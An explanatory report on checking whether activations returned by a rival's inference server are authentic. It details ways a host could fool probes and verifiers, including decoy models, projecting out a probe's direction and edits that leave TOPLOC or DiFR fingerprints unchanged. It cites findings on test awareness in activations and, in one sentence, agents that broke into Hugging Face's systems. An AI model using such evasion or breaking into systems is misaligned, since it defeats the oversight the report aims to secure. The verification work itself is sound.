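# Detecting Falsified or Substituted Activations from a Rival's Inference Server

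## What the inspector receives and how it can be false

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Developers of the strongest models rarely share these weights, so an outsider who wants to examine such a model sends text to the developer's machines and works with what they return. This is usually more text, but it can also include activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes while producing its answer. Evaluators can sometimes learn things from activations that the answer does not reveal.

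The inspector queries a model and receives activations from the host, which controls the machines that produce them. These activations are good evidence only if they are authentic. If the two parties are rivals, such as states that have agreed to limit certain kinds of AI, the host may prefer to send activations from a tamer model or to alter the real ones. Activations are lists of numbers, and nothing in them shows where they came from. Researchers have mostly studied a commercial form of this problem, in which a customer suspects a provider of serving a cheaper model than the one advertised.

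### From text to token

The server splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each token. Each list then passes through the model's layers in order. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, does a further calculation on each token separately, and adds the results to the token's list. A token's list after a given layer is its activation, or hidden state, at that layer.

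After the last layer, the server multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by the last weight matrix, the output matrix $W$, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary: $z = Wh$. (Most models rescale $h$ first.) It then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

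A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A model that is given a finished text therefore computes the same activations, apart from small numerical noise, as if it had generated the text itself. A cheating host can use this to generate a text with one model and submit activations from another.

In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, each token produces about 655,000 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each. A 1,000-token exchange produces over a gigabyte, so an inspector would normally get activations from only a few agreed layers.

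| Quantity | Ordinary text interface | Interface with activation access |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | goes to the inspector | goes to the inspector |
| Log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) | sometimes | sometimes |
| Hidden states | stay with the host | agreed layers go to the inspector |
| Output matrix and all other weights | stay with the host | stay with the host |

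Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, order these quantities from the output to scores or log-probabilities, then the last hidden layer, and then inward to the first. Evaluators more often speak of black-box access (text only), grey-box access (some internals) and white-box access (everything). An interface can offer some grey-box and white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The inspector then chooses the input text, and the host controls everything after that, including any hidden instructions it places in front of the inspector's text.

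Evaluators want activations because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), in which the model evaluator Apollo Research argues for more access, cites Anthropic's own analysis of its Mythos Preview model. That analysis found awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5% in the activations and 0.8% in the model's written reasoning. The inspector may not need many layers. When Goyal and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect lies in four open models, the step that mattered was access to the hidden layer nearest the output.

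Hosts have reason to withhold the weights, since anyone who has them has the model. They are also wary of sharing activations. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer has reason to keep activations private to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct the model. A state would worry about this at least as much as a company, so even an honest host will probably negotiate over how many layers and queries the inspector gets.

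### Four ways to falsify the report

Suppose State B has declared a model, and inspectors from State A want to know whether it could break into a power company's network. They send the model tasks of that kind and receive the answers, along with activations from layer 40. They then apply a probe, a small classifier that scores the activations for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming.

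State B's server could run last year's model, which is bad at hacking, as a decoy under the declared model's name. Its answers would be weak, and the probe would find no sign of holding back because the old model would be performing at its full ability. The inspectors would see consistent evidence about the wrong model.

A slightly altered copy of the declared model is a decoy that is much harder to recognise. State B might train the declared model further until the model can no longer write working attack code. The altered copy behaves as before on nearly every other subject, and its activations stay close to the original's. A commercial provider might instead serve a compressed copy, which stores each weight in, say, 4 bits instead of 16 and so needs a quarter of the memory. Altered copies of either kind are the hardest to detect by comparing activations, because the inspector must tell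 a small deliberate change from ordinary noise.

The third method, editing activations, leaves the model alone. State B runs the declared model on the inspectors' tasks, lets it underperform, and changes the numbers before sending them. It needs a guess at what the probe picks up, which it can get by averaging the model's activations over tasks where it holds back, averaging them again over tasks where it does not, and taking the difference. Scaled to length 1, that difference is a direction $v$. For each activation $h$ the host then sends

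$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which has no component along $v$ at all, so a probe that relies on $v$ gets the same reading everywhere. The change can be slight. If $h$ has length 100 and its component along $v$ is 5, the edit moves the activation by 5% of its length. Editing does leave a trace, though. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) observes that a server can manipulate internal activations but not the input layer, which the query itself determines. Starting from there, anyone who holds the weights can work out what the later activations should be. The verifier in that work does hold the weights. State A's inspectors do not.

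Finally, State B could serve answers from the declared model but report activations from a harmless one, which processes the finished text in a single pass to produce the layer-40 activations. State B might do this if it feared that the inspectors could also reach the declared model through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. *VeriLLM* (2025), a proposal for checking models that strangers run, describes the reverse arrangement, which saves compute. A small model writes the text, and the large model then makes one pass over it to produce plausible hidden states.

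### Authenticity as four claims

To call the activations authentic is to make four separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. *Integrity*: nobody changed the numbers between computing them and sending them.
2. *Computation*: a particular set of weights produced them from the inspector's input.
3. *Identity*: those weights are the declared model.
4. *Use*: the declared model is the one that the host actually uses.

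The server can send activations unaltered and still mislead the inspectors if it computed them on a different input. For example, the inspectors might send a request to plan an attack on a power grid, while the server runs the model on a request to explain how grids are protected and returns those activations. Goyal and colleagues tested a related trick on 1,500 small classifiers, asking whether an auditor could tell that a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor's success depended on access to the models' internals, although these models were tiny compared with a language model. Cryptography alone does not prevent this kind of substitution. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the reported data before the verifier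 asks to see any of it. Liu states that this does not prove the provider computed the data on the requested input.

In a plain decoy, the computation is correct but the model's identity is false. The server runs last year's model, instead of the one being inspected, on exactly the text the inspectors sent. An expert who reran last year's model on that text would get the same numbers.

The hardest case is when State B runs the declared model faithfully for every query from State A, while its own hackers use another model that it has never declared. The activations are then genuine, and no test of them could expose the other model, because it took no part in producing them. Companies have a motive for something similar. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may want to swap versions between testing and release so that each looks its best. Even without bad intent, the model that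 evaluators test can differ from the one the public gets, as miclchen notes alongside a list of such tests in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

Editing therefore breaks integrity, and a decoy, whether an old model or an altered copy, breaks identity. A parallel run also breaks identity if a harmless model supplies the activations. If the declared model supplies them for text that another model wrote, integrity, computation and identity all hold, but the inspector mistakes the text for the declared model's behaviour. *DiFR* (2025) makes this point about a family of checks that show a text and its activations are consistent with each other, but not that the model sampled the text.

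### Who has a copy of the weights

How much of this an inspector can check depends mostly on who else has the declared weights. Checking is easy when the inspector has a reference copy, meaning a trusted copy of those weights, because it can repeat the run and compare the results (recomputation). A match, up to numerical noise, supports integrity, computation and identity together. Much of the commercial work assumes something similar. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), for instance, the customer can query a trusted deployment of the model, such as the original vendor's service, though it sees only text. Between rival states, the inspector would have a reference copy mainly if the host declared that it was running a model with public weights.

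In an intermediate case, the reference copy sits in a facility that both sides control and neither can open alone. The inspector submits the activations it received and learns only whether they match. The security company Tinfoil (2026) describes the closest design so far, a commercial one developed with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. It lets an auditor capture activations inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which software it runs, while the weights stay inside. This description comes from the vendor, and the design assumes that both parties trust the chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting about verification, adds that current systems of this kind typically cannot handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and that they offer limited protection against sophisticated physical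 attacks.

A joint facility depends on the host to supply the reference copy, and better chips would not fix that weakness. If State B deposits the tame model and runs the same model on its inspection server, every recomputation will match. The inspectors will have shown that the server runs the deposited model, but not that State B uses that model outside the inspection.

Often only the host has the weights. The inspector then cannot rerun the computation, and the declared model's name does not identify particular weights unless the host has fixed them in advance, such as by publishing a hash. Even a check that never reruns the model may depend on earlier access to it. Liu's verifier, for example, scores the reported data against a public library of 96 measurements taken from honest runs, so someone other than a suspect host must have had the genuine model at some point. If the model is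 secret, State A could build such a library only from activations that State B had sent it.

### Cheating to save money, cheating to conceal

Most experiments on these checks assume a provider who cheats for profit. *One Token Is Enough* describes an adversary that wants to serve as cheaply as possible without being detected, and sorts such providers by effort. Some silently substitute a cheaper model, some recognise known audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model, and some try to imitate the genuine model's answers. Liu's analysis also depends on this motive. A provider can pass the check by writing answers with a cheap model while running the advertised model alongside it to have real data to report. On Liu's test system, this takes 97% as long as honest service, so a provider seeking profit has little reason to do it.

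That argument does not apply to State B, which wants to hide a model, not gain the 3%. Running two models takes little compute at the scale of an inspection. Ten thousand queries of a thousand tokens each make ten million tokens a day, or about 116 a second, which is a small load for a single data centre. State B also knows that everything arriving through the inspection channel comes from an inspector, whereas a commercial provider has to guess which prompts are audits.

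A state can also prepare for longer than Liu's attackers did. Liu's check caught every attacker tested, including altered copies, but those copies were only lightly altered, with small add-on weights trained for up to 3,000 steps. Liu does not claim to detect a fully retrained model, and a state with months of warning could retrain one with the inspection in mind. The hardware is also a problem because the host owns the building. *AViD Workshop 2026* judges that attestations, signed statements by a chip about what it has loaded, are probably not enough on their own when a state-level adversary controls the data centre, and suggests adding outside physical measurements such as power consumption.

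Checks from the commercial literature that work by making fraud unprofitable are worth very little against a state. A check that relies on false numbers being hard to produce, however much the attacker spends, may still work against a state, provided that the researchers allowed attackers enough time and computing power.

### Access as of December 2026

Outside evaluators had better access in December 2026 than a year earlier, but most of the new access was not to activations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that most third-party evaluations still tested versions of a model through a remote interface. The exceptions were small. In March, one person from the evaluator METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its agents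 had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, but they could not query the model mainly involved. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with access like an employee's. Those evaluators would learn a great deal, but any activations they received would still come from the host's machines.

The rules are vague where they exist. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give outside evaluators sufficient access, including access to internal components where appropriate, but it does not define "appropriate" (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). In the United States, six companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines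 that followed. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but none of the listed commitments concerns activations. Today's audits would not settle whether activations are authentic either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance, only the highest of which can rule out serious deception by the audited company, and they judge the top two not yet feasible.

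Some governments examine foreign models with the developer's consent. The UK AI Security Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards, but does not mention activations. Britain's testing regime was still voluntary in August, when the responsible minister declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

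Britain and the American companies are on friendly terms, but the arrangements announced between the United States and China are much more limited. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported in September that the two governments would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. At a later meeting in Shenzhen, their leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how that would work. As reported, neither arrangement lets one government query the other's models, let alone receive their activations.

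## When two activations count as the same

An inspector with a reference copy of the model can check State B's activations by recomputing them. The inspector gives the copy the whole exchange, including State B's answer, and the copy computes every token's layer-40 activation in a single pass. According to *DiFR*, such a pass processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the text one token at a time. The inspector then compares the reported activation $h$ with the recomputed one $\hat h$, for instance by dividing the length of their difference by the length of $\hat h$, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert / \lVert \hat h\rVert$.

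Computers round the results of arithmetic, so activations from honest runs differ slightly, and the inspector has to decide how much difference to accept. A dishonest host can hide an edit that stays within that limit.

An inspector who holds the copy could study $\hat h$ and ignore what State B sent, so comparing the two matters more in a joint facility, where the inspector never sees $\hat h$.

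### Why honest runs differ

Most large models run in 16-bit formats, which keep only a few significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. In one of these formats, BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same answer for these numbers.

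Each number in an activation depends on sums with thousands of terms. A chip splits each sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the results. The software chooses the split to suit the size of the job, which depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. The server may therefore add the terms for the same request in a different order when it is busy.

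*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that the effect can change a model's answers. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times. It used greedy decoding, in which the server always picks the most probable token, so all the answers should have been identical. The company got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *DiFR* cites the 80 different answers as a reason not to expect exact matches.

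Recomputation avoids the split between Queens and New York City because the reference copy processes the answer the host sent. The small differences in the activations remain.

Different chips also add numbers in different orders. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic on three Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's standard code. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three chips. Where two chips disagreed, 88–99% of the numbers differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. Lower precision makes the differences larger. In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of the vectors that search systems compute from text, changing the batch size shifted individual numbers by up to about $10^{-7}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-4}$ in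 16-bit.

A change of software can make a much larger difference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that one model's hidden states differed by 1–5% of their length between two versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The edit that removed the component along $v$ moved an activation by 5%, so an inspector who accepted both versions of CUDA and looked only at the overall distance could miss that edit.

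### Setting a threshold

*DiFR* treats the decision as a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that the host ran the declared model as agreed and any differences are numerical noise. To calibrate the test, the verifier runs the model honestly on every setup it is willing to accept and measures how far each result lies from the reference. It then sets a threshold that only a small share of honest results exceed, such as 1%, and this share is the false-alarm rate. The miss rate is the share of dishonest results that stay under the threshold, and the verifier can estimate it only for the kinds of cheating it has tried.

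Suppose honest distances average 1 unit with a standard deviation of 0.3, while distances from an altered copy average 1.2 with the same standard deviation. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is $1 + 2.33 \times 0.3 \approx 1.7$, and about 95% of the altered copy's tokens fall below it. If the inspector averages over 100 tokens whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.03 and the threshold drops to 1.07. The altered copy's average then falls below the threshold less than once in 100,000 tests.

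*DiFR*'s results show the same gain from averaging. The tests compared activations in compressed form and scored each detector from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), counting only thresholds with false-alarm rates below 1%. For the model Qwen3-30B, the score for detecting a copy with 4-bit weights was 0.67 from one token and 1.00 from four. Storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits was harder to detect, with scores of 0.51 from one token, 0.93 from eight and 0.998 from sixteen.

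Averaging does not remove a consistent difference between setups. If the inspector in the example also accepts an older chip whose honest distances average 1.3, the threshold must be above 1.3. The altered copy, at 1.2, then passes no matter how many tokens the inspector collects. A host that knows this can run on the accepted setup closest to the reference and use the rest of the allowed distance for an edit.

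*DiFR* found that the verifier needed more activation data when the host used different hardware. When host and verifier both used Nvidia's H200 chip, the verifier needed 0.28 bytes of activation data per token to detect the 8-bit change with a score of 0.999. When the host used the older A100, it needed 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much. For the same model, the researchers left one honest program out of their main pool of accepted setups because its token choices differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit change did. Any list of accepted setups involves judgements like this one. Rival states would have to negotiate the list, and a host that wants to cheat has an incentive to ask for a long one.

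Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, tested how much a computation could be altered without detection by attacking their own check. They set a threshold for each operation in a model, such as a single matrix multiplication, by comparing honest runs in 32-bit arithmetic on four types of chip. Then they searched for small changes, spread over the whole computation, that would stay under every threshold and still make the model prefer a different next token. None of these attacks succeeded, and 1,000 honest runs raised no false alarm. The attacks got further as the thresholds rose. For Qwen3-8B and the tokens closest to the model's own choice, they closed 4.2% of the gap between those tokens and that choice at the calibrated thresholds, 7.9% at twice those thresholds and 11% at three times. Limits based on worst-case rounding theory were looser, and up to 12.6% of attacks on that model got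 past them.

State B has an easier task than these attackers. It can edit the reported numbers directly, without having to change the model's output, and the inspectors see a few layers instead of every operation. But differences between honest runs in *TAO* were typically between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, far too small to hide a 5% edit. To hide one, State B would need an agreement that also accepted differences like those caused by the change of CUDA version.

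### Reproducing a run bit for bit

Cankaya argues that the inspector does not need to allow for any difference between the activations. On this view, differences come from the settings of the run, not from chance, so the activations can be reproduced bit for bit if the host records those settings. The host logs the chip model, the exact weights in the format the server uses, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the server is running, and recording it takes one integer per step.

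To test this, Cankaya ran open models on rented Nvidia chips, typically with texts of about 10,000 tokens, and compared log-probabilities, some of the models' intermediate values and, in one of the two programs tested, hidden states. With the settings fixed, repeated runs gave identical results, even on different cards of the same chip model. Cankaya then varied the settings.

| What changed | Trace in the results |
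|---|---|
| Number format of the weights | yes, among the largest |
| Code for the attention step, which mixes in earlier tokens | yes |
| Chip model | yes |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 | yes, 1–5% of the hidden state's length |
| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9, on the A100 | none |
| Each layer divided among several chips | yes |
| Whole layers placed on different chips | none |
| Batch size, while writing text | usually |
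| Batch size, while reading a finished text | yes for short texts, none above about 4,000 tokens |
| Content of the other requests in the batch | none |

If reproduction works, the threshold is zero and any edit to the activation shows up as a mismatch. False entries in the log would not help State B much, because the inspector would still compute an honest activation, just for different settings. Even a few thousand plausible combinations of settings would be very unlikely to include one that produces the activation with its component along $v$ removed.

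The inspector may not need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. For one attention block of a small model, Qwen3-4B, at 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million numbers compared. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the strongest models. Cankaya expects it to extend to them. It also covers only Nvidia chips, so a state that used its own chips would have to let the other side study how they round.

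The list of settings may also be incomplete. Cankaya found one source of true randomness in some code for low-precision weights, which adds partial sums in whatever order they finish. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports another on Nvidia's H100. Under the default attention code, repeated runs of one request gave different answers even with nothing else in the batch. At the 280th step, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two candidates. With that code switched off, the runs matched.

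They also tested what happens when other requests share the batch. With ordinary batching, only 52.59% of pairs of runs produced the same text. When they fixed the shape of the batch, every pair matched, but this result holds only for a given chip, software and batch size, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models. An inspector should therefore check that the host's actual setup is repeatable before relying on it. Otherwise State B could deliberately choose unrepeatable code and blame any mismatch on noise.

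The inspector could instead insist on a reproducible mode. According to *Vosti* (2026), a project to formally verify such software, the serving programs vLLM and SGLang and the Chinese company DeepSeek have already brought such modes into production. Cooper and colleagues went further and wrote matrix-multiplication code that gave identical bits on all three of their chips, though it does not cover attention. The usual objection is that reproducible modes are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds in the reproducible mode and 26 seconds normally. That slowdown is serious for a commercial service but trivial for an inspection of ten thousand queries, so speed alone would not justify a state's refusal.

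### Rounding, noise and withheld activations

An honest host may still not want to send its exact activations. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovered prompts almost perfectly from the hidden states of several models with public weights. The attack still worked against defences that shuffled the numbers or added noise. The inspector already knows its own prompt, but State B may place secret instructions in front of it. State B may also fear that the activations would help someone reconstruct the model, a concern Bucknall and colleagues noted among companies. It could therefore ask to round the activations, add noise or withhold some.

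Rounding does little harm if both sides fix the rule beforehand, because the inspector can round the recomputed activation in the same way. For example, in an activation of length 100 with 8,192 numbers, a typical number is about 1.1. Suppose each number is rounded to the nearest 0.1. If State B removes a component of 5 along $v$, and $v$ is spread evenly across the numbers, each number shifts by about 0.055 and just over half of the rounded values change. Numerical noise of 0.0001 changes about one in a thousand, because some honest values lie next to a rounding boundary. For instance, 0.2499 rounds to 0.2 but 0.2501 rounds to 0.3. *Signed but Steerable* deals with this by adding a guard width, a narrow band around each boundary in which either rounded value counts as a match.

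Random noise is harder to check, because the inspector cannot reproduce it. Suppose the two sides agree that State B may add noise with a total length of 4.5, or about 0.05 per number. State B can leave out the noise and subtract 4.5 units along $v$ instead. The distance from the recomputed activation is then exactly what the agreement allows, but the component along $v$, which the probe measures, has fallen from 5 to 0.5.

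A comparison along $v$ alone would expose this, because genuine noise would shift that component by only about 0.05. The same comparison helps against edits hidden in numerical noise, provided the inspector tests the right direction. More simply, State B could send its exact activations to the joint facility, which would check them and add the noise itself before passing them on. Without such an arrangement, adding more noise for privacy leaves more room for edits. Since the attack by Thomas and colleagues survived the noise they tried, a host serious about secrecy will probably ask for more noise.

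Withholding activations is safe only if both sides agree in advance which layers and tokens State B may withhold. If State B can choose after seeing the questions, it can withhold the activations in which the probe would have found signs of underperformance and say that it is protecting its secrets.

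## Fingerprints: short summaries of activations

A host can send a short summary of each activation, called a fingerprint, instead of the whole activation. The verifier recomputes the activation on a reference copy, summarises it by the same rule and compares the two summaries.

An inspection hardly needs fingerprints to save space. Ten thousand queries of a thousand tokens each produce about 160 gigabytes of activations per layer, at 8,192 numbers per token, which would fit on a single disk. Ordinary traffic produces much more. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that the final hidden states of 100,000 queries to the open model Llama 3.1 70B, at 4,096 tokens each, would fill 6.7 terabytes. Their fingerprints of the same queries would take about 3.3 gigabytes.

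Fingerprints of ordinary traffic could help State A check whether State B really uses the model it declared. State B could log a fingerprint for every request to its declared service, and a joint facility could rerun a random few on the reference copy. State A would learn whether the declared model had processed those requests, without having to read them. Faking these fingerprints would take more compute than faking an inspection, because State B would have to run the declared model in parallel across the whole service. A pass over finished text is three to five times faster than writing it, so the extra compute would be roughly a fifth to a third of what honest service uses. A state could supply that much. It could also leave its secret traffic out of the log, and the fingerprints would not reveal the omission.

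Fingerprints also help keep the model secret, because inspectors can learn far less about it from a fingerprint of 32 numbers than from an activation of 4,096. Someone who could run the model on a guess at a hidden instruction could still use the fingerprint to confirm that guess, but State A's inspectors cannot run the model.

### Keeping the largest entries

TOPLOC (Ong et al.) summarises the final hidden state of one token in every 32. The host records the positions and values of the 128 entries with the largest magnitude.

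Rounding affects large entries less than small ones. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the small remainder is mostly rounding error. Ong and colleagues measured this on 2,000 queries to Llama 3.1 8B by comparing exponents, the part of a stored number that gives its power of two. At the 2,048th token, the exponents of the 128 largest entries matched on recomputation 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 entries.

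Storing 128 pairs directly would take 768 bytes, at 4 bytes per position and 2 per value. A polynomial reduces this to 258 bytes. For example, if the host kept only the value 10 at position 3 and the value 18 at position 7, the line $y = 2x + 4$ would pass through both points, and the host would send just the coefficients 2 and 4. A verifier who also finds the largest entries at positions 3 and 7 gets 10 and 18 from the formula. A verifier who finds a large entry at position 5 instead gets 14, which is unrelated to the activation, and so sees a mismatch. With 128 entries, the curve is a polynomial with 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each. The host avoids rounding by doing the arithmetic in whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, and uses the last 2 bytes for a number that shortens the positions.

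Whole hidden states for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes, about a thousand times as much as their fingerprint. Summarising only one token in 32 reduces the size by a factor of 32, and keeping 128 of that token's 4,096 entries, without their positions, reduces it by another factor of 32.

To check a fingerprint, the verifier recomputes the hidden state, finds its 128 largest entries and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. It then compares the polynomial's values with the recomputed entries, first by exponent and, where the exponents match, by mantissa. The mantissa gives a number's position between one power of two and the next, in 128 steps for the BF16 format. The fingerprint passes if at most 38 exponents differ and the mantissa differences have a mean of at most 10 steps and a median of at most 8.

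Ong and colleagues set these limits by looking at honest runs of three open models with 8 to 10 billion weights. They varied the chip, split the model across two chips and swapped the code for the attention step. The worst honest fingerprint had 28 differing exponents. Then they tried substitutions:

| What the host changed | Smallest difference from the reference |
|---|---|
| A different model, including Llama 3.1 70B in place of 8B | 125 of 128 exponents |
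| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | 95 exponents |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | 74 exponents |
| Short hidden instruction to praise tacos | 67 exponents |
| 16-bit arithmetic where the verifier expected 32-bit | mean mantissa difference over 100 times the limit |

The paper reports that the check was 100% accurate, but all of these changes are large. Ong and colleagues say that 8-bit arithmetic differed only slightly from 16-bit, and that slight further training would be much harder to detect than a different model. State B would use that kind of training to make a model forget how to write attack code.

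The verifier would need fingerprints from the layer that the inspectors' probe reads. If State B edits the layer-40 activations on their way to the inspectors, a fingerprint of the final hidden state would not change.

### Multiplying by a random matrix

Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, uses every entry of the activation. The host and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same $k \times D$ matrix $P$, where $D$ is the number of entries in an activation. The rows of $P$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The host sends $f = Pa$ for its activation $a$, and the verifier computes $\hat f = P\hat a$ from the recomputed activation $\hat a$. The score is the distance $\lVert f - \hat f\rVert$.

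That distance depends only on the difference $\delta = a - \hat a$, because $f - \hat f = P\delta$. To see how much of $\delta$ survives, extend the $k$ rows to a full set of $D$ perpendicular directions. The squared length of $\delta$ is the sum of its squared components along all of them. Since the directions are random, each squared component has the same expected value, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/D$, and the fingerprint keeps $k$ of them:

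$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P\delta\rVert^2 = \frac{k}{D}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

The squared distance varies with the matrix drawn. When $k$ is much smaller than $D$, its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2/k}$ times its mean.

With $k = 32$ and $D = 4096$, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 128 on average, and the distance by a factor of about 11. An edit of length 5 then moves the fingerprint by about 0.44, still ten times the 0.044 or so caused by noise of length 0.5 from an honest server. The relative spread of the squared distance is $\sqrt{2/32} = 0.25$, so the edit would usually move the fingerprint by between 0.38 and 0.49.

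With fewer rows, the result depends more on luck. The squared distance has a 39% chance of being less than half its expected value with two rows, and a less than 1% chance with 32 rows. Averaging over tokens does not help against an edit that always removes the same direction $v$, because a matrix that happens to map $v$ to a short vector does so for every token. The verifier should prefer more rows to more tokens against such an edit.

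*DiFR* tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B, with 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. The honest setups included two types of Nvidia chip, models on one chip or split across four, and two serving programs. The dishonest ones used 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache of earlier tokens, the wrong random seed for choosing tokens, or a slightly wrong temperature (the setting that controls how random those choices are).

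For Qwen3-30B, Activation-DiFR detected the compressed versions within a few tokens but could not detect a wrong seed or temperature. Even with 16 tokens, it scored 0.51 on the wrong seed and temperature, barely better than guessing. It missed them because the seed and temperature affect only which token the server picks, and the verifier recomputes activations for whatever text it gets. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also notes that a fingerprint cannot show that the model wrote the text. *DiFR* pairs Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens.

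### Edits that leave the fingerprint unchanged

A matrix with 32 rows measures an activation along 32 directions. If $D = 4096$, the activation can change along the 4,064 directions perpendicular to all the rows without altering the fingerprint. A random edit will almost never lie entirely within those directions, but someone who knows the matrix can construct an edit that does. In *DiFR*'s scheme, the host knows the matrix because it computes the fingerprint.

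State B's earlier edit removed the component of $h$ along $v$. To hide this from the fingerprint, State B first works out the part of $v$ that the matrix registers, $P^{\top}Pv$, and leaves that part alone:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,(v - P^{\top}Pv).$$

Now $Ph' = Ph$ exactly. The component along $v$ falls from 5 to about $5/128$, or 0.04, so the probe detects almost nothing. The edit still moves the activation by nearly 5 units, so a comparison of whole activations would easily detect it.

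TOPLOC has a similar gap, and State B doesn't need to know any matrix to exploit it. State B can leave the 128 largest entries unchanged and edit only the other 3,968, skipping any that would grow into the top 128. If $v$ is spread evenly over all 4,096 entries, this edit reduces the component along $v$ from 5 to about 0.16 without changing the fingerprint.

For Activation-DiFR, the verifier can address this problem by drawing the matrix only after State B has fixed its activations. State B then has to choose its edit without knowing the matrix, and the formula above gives how much of the edit will show. However, this loses much of the reduction in storage, because State B cannot compute the fingerprint until it knows the matrix and must keep the whole activations until then. For a service handling 100 billion tokens a day, that is about 1.6 petabytes per layer per day. Letting State B regenerate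 the activations after the draw would avoid the storage, but State B could then serve the traffic with a different model and run the declared model only after the draw.

Ong and colleagues considered a different forgery, in which a small model imitates the large model's last layer. They thought it unlikely because a small model that reliably reproduced those hidden states would be about as capable as the large one. This argument applies only to a host that wants to avoid running the large model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents another attack as realistic, in which a host that knows the declared weights gets its output from a substitute model and then constructs activations to pass a check against those weights.

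### Compressed copies and the 100% claim

*DiFR* disagrees with Ong and colleagues about how well TOPLOC works. It reports that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as compressed weights. Activation-DiFR, by contrast, detects a copy of Qwen3-30B with 4-bit weights from two tokens, scoring 0.9997 across all thresholds and 0.985 under the 1% limit on false alarms used for the earlier scores.

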